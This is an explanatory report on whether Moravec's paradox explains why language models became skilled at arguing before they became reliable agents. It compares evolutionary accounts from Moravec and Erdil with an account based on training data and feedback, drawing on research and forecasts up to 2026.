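# Moravec's paradox as an explanation of why language models argue well and act poorly

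## What Moravec observed and how it was applied to language models

Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning tasks people find hard were easy for computers, while perception and movement, which people find easy, were hard. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* contains its best-known statement. Moravec had checkers programs and robot arms in mind. Since about 2024, some researchers have applied the idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Those models could write a competent essay, or argue either side of a case, some years before anyone could rely on one to finish a day's work unsupervised. The extended claim, as this report calls it, is that the pattern Moravec saw in robots also explains why language models became strong with words before they became reliable at acting on their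 own.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that continues a text. Gurevich and Blass (2024), in *On logic and generative AI*, describe it as two files, a huge data file that reflects what the model learned in training and a short algorithm that uses it. The algorithm starts from the user's query, infers the next word (strictly a token, often only part of a word), adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer sequence.

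The contents of the large file come mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. When a prediction is poor, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. Gurevich and Blass quote an estimate of the amount of text from Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural network research: about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. LeCun gave the figure to argue that this is relatively little data, since he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as many bytes through the eyes. Pretraining gives a model much of its verbal skill, meaning its ability to produce text that people find fluent, informative or persuasive.

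Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task repeatedly, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well. Scoring is easy for verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check automatically, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. It is much harder for judgement tasks, such as choosing a research direction, which have no quick or clear test of success.

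An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as running code or using websites, to reach a goal with little human help. Agents are built much like chatbots, but software around the model repeatedly reads parts of its output as commands, carries them out, and adds the results to the text from which the model continues. Their work is more demanding because a mistake in an early step may still cause problems many steps later. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports that sellers promise companies agents that will write and ship code overnight or clear a backlog of tickets while the staff sleep. Researchers test whether agents can use tools, plan in several steps, coordinate with other agents and keep working for long periods. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on such tests and found the same failures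 recurring in otherwise unrelated tests. A common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to do it.

### Blocks, chess and the digits of pi

Moravec's paradox predates language models. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, describes its origin as a disappointment. By 1965 programs could do calculus, play a respectable game of checkers and find proofs in geometry and logic. In the early 1970s research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers so that the reasoning programs could collect information directly from the world. The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, often failed completely, and performed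 worse than a six-month-old child.

Marvin Minsky, who built one of these block-stacking robots at MIT with Seymour Papert, describes the work in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986). The robot had a mechanical hand with touch sensors in its fingertips, and a camera whose programs had to pick out the edges of the blocks and recognise the hand itself. When vision proved unreliable, the group wrote more programs that used touch to confirm what the camera seemed to show. Other programs made plans, and still others checked at every step that the planned action had happened. The group also had trouble getting the machine not to reuse blocks that were already part of the tower. Some of the difficulty therefore lay outside seeing and moving, in keeping track of what the robot had already done and noticing when events departed from the plan. This part sounds much more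 like later complaints about software agents than the usual summary of the paradox would suggest.

Moravec had come to the same view from computer vision. As a doctoral student at Stanford in 1978, he disagreed with the laboratory's founder, John McCarthy, who held that existing computers needed only the right programs to be fully intelligent. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998) attributes his doubt to the computing time that vision required. A single image from the robot's camera contained a million points. The computer took seconds just to access every point, minutes to find a few extended patterns, and hours to match the views from two eyes.

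In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it had proved "comparatively easy" to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He attributed the difference to evolution, since natural selection had worked on seeing and moving for vastly longer than on abstract thought. He recalled that in the early 1970s some creators of successful reasoning programs had suspected a different cause for the poor progress in robotics, namely the intellectual abilities of the people who went into it, but the accumulating demonstrations counted against this.

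Three years later Moravec quantified the comparison. He rated the average computer of 1991 as a million times more powerful than a human at arithmetic, about equal in very narrow areas of rational thought such as playing chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception and controlling movement. He illustrated the arithmetic gap with the calculation of pi. William Shanks published 707 digits in 1873 after several years of work by hand, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a new computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months. For perception, Moravec had to estimate. He compared the retina's circuits with computer vision programs that do similar work, and calculated that matching one retina would take a billion computations per second and matching a whole brain would take ten trillion. He put desktop machines of the day at about a thousandth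 of the retina's rate, which makes their gap with the whole brain closer to ten million than one million. The figure was only an order-of-magnitude estimate, extrapolated from the one large circuit in the nervous system that anyone understood well.

Chess was the clearest example because it involves both choosing moves and handling pieces. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played among the top hundred players in the world, but somebody had to type in the moves. The only robots available to find and move the pieces on an ordinary board were complicated and unreliable.

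Later retellings of the 1991 text tend to omit two details. First, Moravec counted common-sense knowledge, along with perception, among the things that are hard for machines, remarking that a medical diagnosis program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Second, he was explaining the state of machines at the time and did not think the gap was permanent. He expected computer hardware to match even the well-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years, and he sketched generations of robots that would acquire animal skills first and combine them with reasoning programs around 2030 to 2040.

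### Minsky, Brooks and Pinker

Other people made much the same observation in the same years, though they did not all mean the same thing by it. Minsky explained it by the variety of knowledge that common sense requires, not by evolution. In *Uncommon Sense*, another section of *The Society of Mind*, he points to a 1956 program that solved hard problems in mathematical logic and a 1961 program that did college calculus. Neither contained more than about a hundred facts, most of them rather alike. A child who builds a house of blocks needs to know about shapes, colours, space, time, support and balance, and each of these kinds of knowledge has its own form of representation and its own skills for using it. On this view, common sense requires many more kinds of knowledge than expertise does, although an expert has a great deal of knowledge of a few kinds. Minsky thought people fail to notice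 this because "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, held a view closer to Moravec's. A course sheet from MIT OpenCourseWare asks students to attack or defend Brooks's position that language and problem solving must be easy compared with moving around and surviving, because they took hardly any time to evolve. In a 2002 book, Brooks wrote that early researchers took intelligence to consist of "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", and so left out tasks such as telling a coffee cup from a chair. His remedy was to build robots that sensed and acted but had no reasoning component. Minsky considered real robots a waste of time because he thought researchers could learn nearly everything from simulated ones.

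In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". This version omits Moravec's list of particular skills and keeps only the reversal of easy and hard. It is roughly the version in circulation now, and it is a much broader claim than Moravec's because it seems to cover any task.

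The versions of the paradox differ on whether language is easy or hard for machines. Brooks counted it among the easy things, but Minsky did not. In a talk reproduced in Edge's *Expertise vs. Common Sense*, Minsky said that by 1980 there were thousands of specialised programs but none that could do what a typical five-year-old does, and added that a five-year-old can beat an adult in an argument if the adult is wrong enough. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, an essay on why AI forecasts keep failing, put carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines and translating between hundreds of languages among the easier ones. ChatGPT appeared the following year. Brooks's version would lead one to expect a machine that converses and argues well, but such a machine fits poorly with Minsky's and Mitchell's versions. Anyone who says that language models bear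 out "Moravec's paradox" should therefore say which version they mean.

### From robots to language models

A November 2024 remark by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, did the most to link Moravec's paradox to language models. He was responding to FrontierMath, a new mathematics test on which the best models solved less than 2% of the problems, although they scored above 90% on older tests. The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence* reports that Karpathy saw this as a new aspect of the paradox. He said models could solve complex closed problems if the user presented the description "neatly on a platter", but struggled to string together long, autonomous sequences of problem solving that a person would find very easy. Although the models were approaching expert ability, he said "you wouldn't hire" one over a person "for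 the most menial jobs". He asked for tests of tasks that seem easy but are hard for models.

Karpathy replaces the ability that Moravec described as hard for machines, sensorimotor skill (perceiving the physical world and moving in it), with persistence. A long piece of office work on a computer doesn't require a body. The link between the two abilities is that people find both easy, or that Karpathy supposes they do.

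A month later, Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, made the case at more length and stayed closer to Moravec's original argument. He notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at marking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Erdil, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, extended the evolutionary reasoning to language, a recent skill that machines could be expected to acquire before those of a plumber or a surgeon. This explains why chatbots arrived before robots, but not why they arrived before agents. In a later Epoch AI podcast, *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil and his colleagues also discussed agency and common sense under the heading of Moravec's paradox, as practical skills that remained difficult for AI despite its progress in reasoning. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* applies the same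 label to routine and physical tasks.

By 2025 the extension of the paradox to language models had reached the academic literature. In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, Luo, Li and Deng (2025) cite Karpathy for the view that language models are not exempt from the paradox. Their evidence hardly involves long tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, got some one-digit counting questions wrong while doing well on problems that challenge professional mathematicians. In tests with pictures and video, such models came close to human performance at understanding intentions, which children manage at six or seven, but failed badly at a form of perspective-taking that children are said to master at three. Luo and colleagues argue that the models lack "core knowledge", the basic grasp of objects, space, number and other people that a child has before learning anything from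 books.

In another Epoch AI interview, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the interviewer says people typically describe the unevenness of AI abilities with something like Moravec's paradox, then adds that some of the unevenness within mathematics comes from training data. The phrase drew more objections as people used it more loosely. In January 2026, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan described the popular version as the claim that tasks hard for humans are easy for AI, and vice versa. He complained that many AI researchers repeat this as fact although nobody has tested it.

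### Three claims in one

Some of the confusion goes away if one divides the extended claim into parts, each of which could be true or false without settling the next:

1. The profile exists: language models really did become good with words before they became reliable at acting.
2. The profile matches Moravec's pattern: what came early is hard for people, and what came late is easy for them.
3. The profile has the same cause as the one Moravec observed.

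Whether language models argue well and act poorly can be measured, and the answer depends on the date. Karpathy's description fitted the models of late 2024. In February 2026, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison 2026), and credited the newer models with more coherence and tenacity over long tasks. The change has been uneven. In a Microsoft study covered by TechRadar's *Current LLMs introduce substantial errors when editing work documents* in May 2026, Python programming was the only field in which most models were ready for long delegated jobs. Even so, the gap between arguing and acting has narrowed a great deal since 2024, and by late 2026 agents finish long software tasks. Their clearest remaining weakness is judgement where feedback is slow or unclear.

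It is not obvious that the profile matches Moravec's pattern. Chess and calculus are hard for nearly everyone, but a four-year-old can hold an ordinary conversation without having been taught. Long tasks also vary in difficulty. Most adults can easily book a journey, but only people with the training can do a week of software engineering. The match holds only if the things that models learned late are easy for people by some measurable standard, and a few well-chosen examples cannot establish that.

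People who accept the first two parts disagree about the cause. Erdil keeps Moravec's evolutionary account and adds the supply of training data. Luo and colleagues attribute the trouble to the order in which a mind acquires its abilities, since children acquire the simple ones first and models lack them. The mathematician Daniel Litt, in a July 2025 comment quoted by Willison (2025), does not mention Moravec. He thought AI would face much the same obstacles in doing mathematical research on its own as in doing many ordinary jobs, and listed the likely ones: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. The last two point to a rival explanation, the text-and-feedback account, on which machines first acquire the skills that are well documented in text and easy to judge. If that account is right, the resemblance between the robot arm of 1970 and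 the office agent of 2024 could be a coincidence.

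## The evolutionary argument and what it predicts about language and action

Moravec argued that the longer natural selection has worked on a skill, the harder it is to reproduce in a machine. This evolutionary account can explain why language models argue well and act poorly only if language counts as a new skill and acting on one's own as an old one, but Moravec did not classify them that way.

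### From natural selection to computers

In his 1991 essay, Moravec wrote that the survival of humans and their ancestors had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas rational thinking of the kind that chess requires is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. He supposed that selection improves whatever it works on, so large parts of the brain have become efficient at seeing and moving, while the parts that reason are poorly organised and people are not very good at reasoning. People fail to notice this because every human and most animals can see and move, which makes the skill look ordinary, and because nothing else reasoned well enough for comparison until computers did. Programmers therefore match people sooner in reasoning, where the brain's design is mediocre, than in seeing and moving, where it is excellent.

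Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, tried to measure how badly the brain suits its newer tasks. He estimated that a computer would need 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second) to match a whole brain, ten times his 1991 estimate. A person doing general-purpose calculation manages less than a millionth of one MIPS. Chess falls in between. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess with about that efficiency. He needed this assumption for the match to support his estimate, so it isn't independent evidence that brains are bad at chess. The figure for calculation is more reliable because anyone can check it by timing a person doing sums.

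Moravec added that reasoning is easier than perception "in an absolute sense", but his conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, because a low human standard would be enough to make reasoning easier for machines to match. His conclusion does depend on knowing how old a skill is, which is simple to establish for eyesight but much harder for conversation or planning.

### A genome too small for the brain

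In December 2024, Erdil reworked Moravec's argument. He thought it captured something important but was inadequate as it stood, because basic communication is an evolutionarily old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

Erdil's version of the argument starts by comparing how much information the brain and the genome hold. The brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. At one byte per synapse, that makes 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes. (Two bits per pair would give about 750 megabytes, which doesn't change the conclusion.) The genome is therefore more than 100,000 times too small to list the strengths of the brain's connections, and a good part of it is shared with plants, which have no nervous system. Erdil concludes that genes specify the brain's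 general architecture, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and that the rest comes from experience.

Erdil compares evolution to the work of the engineers who design a network and its training procedure, rather than to pretraining. In his comparison, the training is a person's own life. He estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations per second. Thirty years is roughly a billion seconds, so training a brain to that age takes 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least that much computation and far more data, but people still beat them at many tasks. Since neither computation nor data explains the gap, the brain must have better algorithms for those tasks.

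Moravec made a similar count in the 1998 paper. He noted that an insect's genome has room to specify every connection among its hundred thousand neurons, but a human genome does not have room to do the same for a human brain. He compared human brains to blocks of marble that learning carves into individual sculptures. This is hard to reconcile with a passage from *Mind Children*, which "AI as Normal Technology" quotes, where he described a billion years of experience as "encoded" in the sensory and motor parts of the brain. Erdil's version resolves the conflict if most of what evolution stored was a way of learning to see and move.

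The neuroscientist Anthony Zador starts from the same mismatch but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he argues that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome rather than produced by clever learning algorithms. A small genome can't list every connection, but it can contain short rules that generate a lot of structure, much as a few lines of code can draw an elaborate pattern. Both Erdil and Zador have to explain why a young animal needs so few examples compared with an artificial network. Erdil credits a superior method of learning, while Zador credits wiring present at birth. The size of the genome does not decide between them. The evolutionary account requires only that the oldest skills contain the most of evolution's work, which is true on either view. The two views do differ in their practical consequences, because engineers could use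 a better general learning algorithm for many skills at once but might have to work out innate wiring for each skill separately.

### Old, valuable and ordinary

In Erdil's version of the argument, a skill is hard to copy if it is both old and made a large difference to survival and reproduction when done better. Selection is slow even when a trait matters greatly for survival. In laboratory cultures, for example, antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to become predominant in bacteria. Erdil also concedes that extra time helps only if a better design exists. He takes AI's poor performance on some tasks as evidence, though not decisive evidence, that one does.

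Selection of this kind should leave people similar in the abilities it shaped. Nobody expects genes to make one person's metabolism ten times as efficient as another's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. Erdil thinks people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers surpass everyone else, so they rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than controlling their muscles, when the true order is the reverse. The wider the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, the earlier forecasters should expect AI to take over the task.

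In the Epoch AI podcast, Erdil said that Moravec had not made this point explicitly, and supported it with an example from chess. Computers needed about 100,000 times more computing power to climb from a chess rating (Elo) of around 1,200, the level of a middling club player, to around 2,800, the level of a world champion. Human brains differ far less than that in size or energy use. If some people are still that much better than others, selection can't have done much to tune brains for chess.

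Readers of a repost of Erdil's essay tested the idea on sport. One objected that hardly anyone could match an Olympic gymnast, however hard they trained, although movement is about as old as a skill can be. Another replied that the argument covers walking and running, not gymnastics. This reader argued that the best marathon runners take about two hours and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in nine, whereas an ordinary chess player given four and a half times as long to think would still lose to the best. The reply is fair, but it keeps the rule by narrowing the skill from movement to walking and running. It also measures the marathon in hours and chess in wins, so it doesn't show which activity varies more. The first reader offered a simpler explanation, that walking seems easy because nobody remembers learning it.

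The argument also gives us a reason not to judge machines by the abilities that impress us in people. Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the company Mechanize with Erdil, made this point in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. People who do well in programming contests are often good engineers too, but the model that was perhaps best at contest problems was not the best at helping someone write code. The same caution applies to skill at arguing. A person who argues a case well can usually also handle practical tasks such as booking a meeting room, so it was natural to expect the same of a chatbot.

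### Where Moravec put language

The argument so far fits the extended claim, but Moravec himself counted language among the hard skills. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he wrote that computers were "at their worst" at what comes most naturally to humans, such as seeing, hearing, language and common-sense reasoning. He reasoned that large portions of the nervous system are dedicated to these skills, so a computer would have to process as much data as those portions do.

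That reason is about how much brain a skill uses, but elsewhere in the same essay Moravec measured difficulty by evolutionary time. He counted about 300 million years from the first neuron to worms, a similar period from worms to simple vertebrates, and another 300 million years from those to humans. Technology had gone from electronic switches in 1920 to computers in 1950 and "semi-intelligent" machines by 1980, so by analogy he expected truly smart machines by 2010. Vision is hard by both measures, since it is ancient and uses a great deal of brain. Language also uses a great deal of brain but is recent, so the extended claim works only if difficulty depends on age rather than the amount of brain used.

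Twenty years later, in the 1998 paper, Moravec still ranked language among the hardest abilities for machines. He described a "landscape of human competence" with computer performance rising over it like a flood. The water had already covered the lowlands of arithmetic and rote memorisation and reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving. The peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and "social interaction", and he expected the water to cover them within another half century. Machines able to interact as intelligently as any human on any subject would appear only when it had covered the highest peaks. One would not expect from this picture that chatbots could discuss nearly anything while robots still struggled with laundry.

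Moravec's 1991 timetable follows the same order. Robots of 2000 to 2010 would have roughly the brain power of a reptile and follow fixed programs. Those of the 2010s would learn like a small mammal. For example, a robot that kept banging its elbow while chopping beef would gradually switch to its other hand. In the 2020s, robots would rehearse tasks in a simulated kitchen before cooking, and might be as smart as monkeys. Humanlike reasoning would come last, between 2030 and 2040.

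The timetable was a forecast for robots, not for all of AI. Moravec expected the conventional AI industry to go on perfecting reasoning in the meantime, until its programs were "quite superhuman". Those programs lacked knowledge of ordinary things. They worked from small amounts of tidy information that people had prepared, and he thought the robots' simulations would eventually supply the missing knowledge, even details such as the force needed to turn a tap. Language models got much of this knowledge from text instead. None of these three works anticipates learning from text, which is the main reason conversation arrived decades earlier than its place on the landscape implied.

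### How old are language and persuasion?

Erdil answers the difficulty by arguing that language is recent. Simpler communication is old, but he argues that it was under little selection pressure, because an animal gains little by communicating well when the rest of its species communicates badly. The pressure became strong only with rapid cultural evolution in humans. Besiroglu dates advanced language to perhaps 100,000 years ago.

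Erdil ranks chess as the easiest of the three by true difficulty, then language, then muscle control. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997, conversed fluently by 2022, and still lack the general dexterity of a plumber. Erdil's ranking fits this order of progress better than Moravec's landscape does.

Two facts fit the answer less well. The first is that almost everyone learns to hold a conversation, without schooling and to a similar standard, so Erdil's own test of variation between people puts conversation near walking. People differ far more in how well they write essays and legal briefs. The test therefore predicts that machines would write well long before they could chat, but the two abilities arrived more or less together. The second is that a hundred thousand years is about 4,000 human generations, many more than the hundreds that Erdil allows for a very valuable trait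 to spread in bacteria. Language must involve many traits, so 4,000 generations may still be too few to refine it, but its recent origin does not by itself mean that selection had no time to work.

In 2011 the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed, in *Why do humans reason?*, that reasoning evolved to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate other people's arguments. They used this to explain why people are so good at finding support for what they already believe. If they are right, selection worked directly on arguing, which meets Erdil's condition that the skill be valuable. Arguing is still a young skill because it needs language, so the age condition still favours machines.

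Dealing with other people is much older. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar found in 1992 that primates with a relatively large neocortex, the outer part of the brain, live in larger groups, and argued that the need to keep track of relationships drove the growth of primate brains. The evidence is contested. Alex DeCasien and colleagues reported in 2017 that diet predicts primate brain size better than group size does. But if Dunbar is even partly right, Moravec had grounds for placing social interaction on a peak.

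On the evolutionary account, persuasion combines skills of very different ages. Writing a convincing case for an unknown reader mostly takes skill with language. Persuading a particular colleague may depend on knowing whom she trusts, what she is worried about and when to drop the subject. The account predicts that machines would acquire the first skill early and the second late. This fits the claim that language models argue well if "argue well" means writing good arguments, but it does not suggest that models are good at managing a long relationship.

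### How old is agency?

The other half of the extended claim has the same problem with dates. In the April 2025 interview, Patel turned the evolutionary argument against Erdil. He said that humans differ from other animals in their ability to make a long-term plan and carry it out, while animals mostly rely on instinct. If planning evolved recently, then by the same argument AI should acquire it soon.

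Erdil replied that animals already have many of the abilities a worker needs, including the pursuit of long-term goals. Patel cited a lion stalking a gazelle as an example of a goal that evolution had instilled, and Erdil answered that the genome is too small to encode much of that behaviour. In his view, humans surpassed other animals mainly through culture and language, which let them learn from others instead of discovering everything for themselves. He thought that giving AI systems the abilities of animals might be enough to produce general intelligence.

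The same evolutionary principle can lead to opposite forecasts, depending on how a skill is described. An office agent must keep a goal in view, ignore distractions and notice when a plan has failed, as a hunting animal must. It also needs recent skills. People have used web browsers for perhaps thirty-five years and worked on large software projects for not much longer. The evolutionary argument can therefore attribute the agent's failures to the old abilities and its successes to the new ones, unless someone specifies beforehand which of them a given task will test.

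Some failures look like failures of evolutionarily old skills. In the Epoch AI podcast, Erdil described puzzles that Colin Fraser, a critic of language models, had given the models. In one puzzle, one of ten files contained a password worth three dollars, and opening a file cost a dollar. Finding the password would take about five tries on average, so the sensible choice was not to search, but models usually started opening files and lost money. The task is short, needs no specialist knowledge, and resembles an animal's decision about whether a patch of ground is worth digging. Erdil took such cases as evidence that poor agency is a separate defect from losing track of a long task.

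Earlier in the same conversation, in early 2025, Erdil had predicted that AI would probably gain another ability on a par with mathematics before the end of the decade. He was unsure which, but guessed that it would not be agency. The possibilities he named included handling very long inputs and combining text with images and sound. Within about a year, coding agents became dependable enough for Karpathy to change his mind. Erdil could answer that coding is a narrow environment, as he had said of computer games such as StarCraft. In 2025 he proposed testing whether a model could play an arbitrary new game from the online shop Steam without a walkthrough. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam in 2027.

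### Can reasoning stand on its own?

Moravec described reasoning as a thin veneer that works only because much older, mostly unconscious sensorimotor knowledge supports it. Narayanan accepts this description but questions the argument. In AI as Normal Technology, he suggests that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without those older abilities. The programs Moravec admired, such as the 1970s planner STRIPS, worked in small closed worlds with fully specified rules and failed outside them. Reasoning about open-ended matters requires common sense, which everyone who cites the paradox considers hard for machines. If so, narrow problems such as chess and stacking blocks were easy for computers, but reasoning in general never was.

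This is a good objection to Moravec's evidence from before 1990, but it has weakened as an account of what machines can learn. Language models have no bodies, yet they reason about far more than closed games, and in 2026 they produced new mathematics. Narayanan's examples of unsolved reasoning were law and scientific research, where nobody can score millions of attempts quickly. He mentions this lack of feedback as a possible limit on AI reasoning, and it fits the rival explanation better than an evolutionary one.

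Luo and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that models lack the core knowledge on which children build their later abilities. For example, a young child thinks a row of coins contains more when the coins are spread out, and learning that the number stays the same prepares the child for arithmetic. Core knowledge appears too early for children to have learned it through language, whereas a language model learns nearly everything that way. On this view, this gap explains both why models fail at things a toddler can do and why small changes to a hard problem can make them fail. The main evidence comes from picture and video tests of twelve abilities, mostly adapted from classic experiments on children. Larger models did no better than smaller ones at low-level abilities such as taking another person's point of view.

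Whether this is an evolutionary explanation depends on where core knowledge comes from. Children's brains have specialised networks, and the same abilities appear in remote cultures. Both findings suggest that core knowledge is innate, which would fit Zador's view, but some psychologists think that children learn it very early. Luo and colleagues do not settle whether it is innate. They see nothing in the design of language models that would prevent them from acquiring it, and they propose to teach it with large amounts of synthetic training data.

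The proposal makes a bolder prediction than Erdil's, that advanced skills will stay fragile until the simple ones are in place. The tests behind it used models of GPT-4o's generation. Later models reached the research frontier in mathematics despite gaps in counting or perspective-taking, which counts against the prediction. Luo and colleagues had allowed for this, noting that many philosophers think robust reasoning can be achieved in more than one way. The prediction may still hold for physical and social tasks, where misjudging a distance or misreading a colleague matters more.

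### Erdil's forecasts after two years

Erdil ended his essay by predicting that AI would take over some kinds of work relatively early: the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and substantial parts of senior management. He expected plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to be replaced later. He gave no dates, so his predictions can be checked only against the order in which AI takes over these kinds of work.

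His prediction about mathematics came true, and sooner than he had once expected. On the Epoch AI podcast he admitted that he had been too pessimistic in 2023, when he expected gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad to take perhaps twice as long as it did. As late as April 2025 he told Patel that no reasoning model had produced a concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting. By December 2026, according to Mapping Ignorance's *AI agents threaten the whole field of mathematics* (2026), agents had made progress on hundreds of problems that had been open for decades. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, describes OpenAI's release of more than 300 results at once, a month after it announced the solution of a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000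 agents had found that solution in 88 hours, which is hard to describe as arguing without acting.

Frank adds that humans chose the problems and supplied the history of earlier work on them. That matches the forecast, which covered only the abstract reasoning parts of research. Deciding which problem deserves a year's work takes judgement, and these results don't show that AI can do it.

Software engineering also fits, since it was the first kind of office work in which agents became dependable. Art is harder to score because programs were already producing songs, pictures and stories in quantity when Erdil wrote, and he did not say whether success meant volume, sales or the respect of other artists. The contrast with physical work has held so far. Newman (2026) finds in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that virtually all visible progress is still in knowledge work, though Erdil expects robots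 to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

Most of this success does not favour the evolutionary account in particular. Erdil's method also considers training data, and he cited the code on GitHub as a reason to expect progress in software. Someone could have made the same forecast without evolutionary theory by asking which tasks had plenty of training data and a quick way to check answers.

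Running a large organisation is a very new skill, people are bad at it, and the best managers are far better than typical ones, so the evolutionary argument suggests that AI should automate management early. Erdil hedged on this, expecting a severe shortage of data and thinking that AI would make managers more productive without replacing them. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (November 2026) rejected as "totally wrong" the idea that a model like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, on the grounds that models still lack basic abilities to learn. Management also depends on reading and persuading particular people, which Moravec's landscape would place near the summit, so whether it is a recent skill is as debatable as it is for agency. The text-and-feedback account would predict that AI will automate such work late, however recent the skill is, because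 a manager may wait a year to find out whether a reorganisation worked.

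## The argument from written records and cheap feedback

According to the text-and-feedback account, how well a language model learns a skill depends on how well people have documented the skill in text and how easily they can judge it, not on how old the skill is. These two conditions correspond to the two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns what it can by imitating written records, and reinforcement learning then improves whatever somebody can score often and easily. On this account, language models learned to argue before they learned to act because written records are full of arguments but contain little of what people do between starting a piece of work and finishing it.

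### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The first condition goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives cycling and swimming as examples. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, or while believing a wrong explanation. Intellectual skills can be tacit too. Polanyi thought lists of symptoms were useless to medical students until they had learned to apply them at the bedside. The British police of the time had 550 slides of facial features from which a witness could assemble a suspect's face, but the composite was only one clue among others.

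Polanyi also addressed the objection that people teach such skills all the time. He argued that instructions work only because the pupil, in making an intelligent effort to follow them, discovers something the teacher could not put into words. A manual is therefore an incomplete record, which the reader completes by practising. In pretraining, a language model reads the manual but cannot practise the skill.

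The labour economist David Autor turned this into a claim about machines in 2014 and called it Polanyi's paradox. A programmer has to write down the rules of a task, so computers took over bookkeeping and other work with explicit rules, while people kept the work that relied on tacit knowledge. Autor found such work at both ends of the labour market, in professional jobs that required problem-solving and persuasion and in manual jobs that required visual recognition and an understanding of language. This version of Polanyi's paradox can't explain why language models argue well, because it counted persuasion and understanding language among the tasks that would be hard to automate.

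Autor returned to the subject ten years later in a magazine essay, *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024). Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes Autor calling tasks that need tacit knowledge the "Achilles' heel" of computing before AI. The academic version, *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), says AI can combine information and rules with acquired experience. Unlike software before AI, a program that learns from examples can pick up a rule nobody has stated, provided it sees enough cases of people following it.

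### Performing in text and describing in text

How well a machine learns a skill from examples depends heavily on whether the examples show the whole performance, as an essay does. An essay's author may be unable to explain why one paragraph had to come before another, but the order is on the page, and a model that learns to continue millions of essays can learn to order paragraphs without the explanation. Pretraining therefore avoids Polanyi's difficulty for skills whose performance is itself text, such as arguing or summarising.

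A week's work in an office leaves a much thinner record. After a conference, for example, the surviving files are a budget, a programme and some emails. They seldom show which caterer the organiser rang first, why she stopped trusting a quotation, or how she noticed on Wednesday that nobody had booked a projector. A model trained on such files could write a plausible budget or a good guide to organising conferences, even though it had seen hardly any examples of someone noticing such a problem.

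Software falls in between. People have published an enormous number of programs, but mostly as finished code, with much less record of the hours spent finding out why it would not run. Karpathy's experience in October 2025, described in an interview that Willison quotes, fits this. Coding agents did well on boilerplate, the routine code that appears all over the internet, and badly on nanochat, his own compact program for building a chatbot. They kept misinterpreting it because they defaulted to common conventions, which he had not adopted.

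In the same interview, Karpathy was wary of comparisons with brains. He said AI companies build "ghosts" rather than animals, because they train models to imitate what people have put on the internet instead of evolving them. This is a fair objection to expecting models to acquire skills in the order animals did. It does not apply to Erdil's version of the evolutionary account, which depends on how good evolution made people at a skill, not on how machines learn it.

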